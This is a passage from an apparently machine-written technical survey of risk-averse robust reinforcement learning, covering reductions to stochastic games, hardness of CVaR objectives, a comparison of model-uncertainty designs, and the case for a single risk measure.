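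Corresponding strategies produce the same distribution of returns, up to a constant scale factor. The equivalence therefore holds for every law-invariant risk measure, including static CVaR and entropic risk. Each step becomes two in the game, so for discounted rewards the game must use the square root of the original discount factor. Earlier reductions to games covered expected rewards or logical goals such as reaching a target, while the new one covers two-layer objectives whose outer measure is the worst case. It doesn't cover nested CVaR, which is not law invariant, or an outer measure based on a prior.

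The equivalence lets results about difficulty pass between the two fields. The basic question is whether the agent can guarantee a score above a given threshold:

- If the agent sees the full state, this is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games when the objective is the total or long-run average reward. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for those games. This holds for the mean, mean-variance, CVaR and entropic risk. Without ambiguity, the question is solvable in polynomial time for the mean.
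- If the agent sees only part of the state, no algorithm can answer the question in every case for total or average rewards over an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient one is very unlikely.
- With discounting and partial observation, an algorithm can approximate the value to any precision. No algorithm can always decide whether the best CVaR is strictly above a threshold.

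The last result follows from the case of a POMDP that gives a reward of 1 on reaching a target and 0 otherwise. The CVaR of the discounted return at level $\alpha$ is positive exactly when the agent reaches the target with probability above $1-\alpha$, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy that achieves this exists.

These are mostly lower bounds, and they don't show that robust CVaR is harder than robust expected return. Latha and colleagues list upper bounds for CVaR and mean-variance in robust MDPs among the open questions.

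### Fixed models, recursions and the choice of levels

The designs differ in how long one model stays in effect, how the agent can compute a policy, and who decides how cautious to be about each kind of uncertainty.

| Design | Model during a run | Dynamic programming | Who sets the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* | Fixed, and the agent learns about it | Works with the history and remaining target in the state | The designer sets one level, which the adversary divides |
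| Hau and colleagues | Redrawn at every step | Works on the average model | The designer sets one parameter for both |
| Ni and Lai | Fixed in the definition | Works with the remaining target if the model may change during the run | The designer sets the CVaR level and the caps |
| Han and colleagues | Treated as redrawn at every step | Works because both layers are nested | The designer sets both, and data narrow the posterior |
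| Latha and colleagues | The environment may change it at every step | Depends on the risk measure and on what the agent sees | The designer sets the risk measure and the ambiguity set |

Keeping one model fixed for the whole run suits quantities such as friction or pesticide resistance, but the agent then has to remember what it has learned. The objective of Benyamine and colleagues applies a risk measure across the models' expected returns and does not involve updating beliefs during the run. Drawing a new model at every step makes planning easier, but it treats a lasting error as new randomness each time.

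### The case for a single measure

Applying a single risk measure to all the uncertainty requires one parameter instead of two, and a person who loses money or arrives late may not care whether bad luck or a bad model caused it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes used this argument for their offline method, 1R2R.

Chance and doubt may also be impossible to separate from the data. If a new urn is chosen at random before every draw and the urns hold half red balls on average, the results look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, however much the urns differ. Any division between chance and doubt would fit these results equally well. The division can also depend on the period considered. For the automated taxi, traffic is an unknown but fixed feature of the model within a single day, but over a year it varies from day to day.

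A single measure can reproduce the choice of B and C if it is applied to the total return over a long enough period. Suppose the agent must commit to one option from each pair for 100 rounds, and A's failure probability is the same in every round. The pooled CVaR of the total return at level 0.15 is about 800 for A, 927 for B, 1,013 for C and 1,000 for D, so the agent takes B and C. This happens because luck mostly averages out over the 100 rounds, while a wrong model lowers the return in all of them.

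This works only when the total is what matters. If each round affects a different passenger or patient, a good result for one person does not make up for a bad result for another. The designer may then want an inner measure for the risk each person faces and an outer measure for the chance that the model is wrong for all of them.
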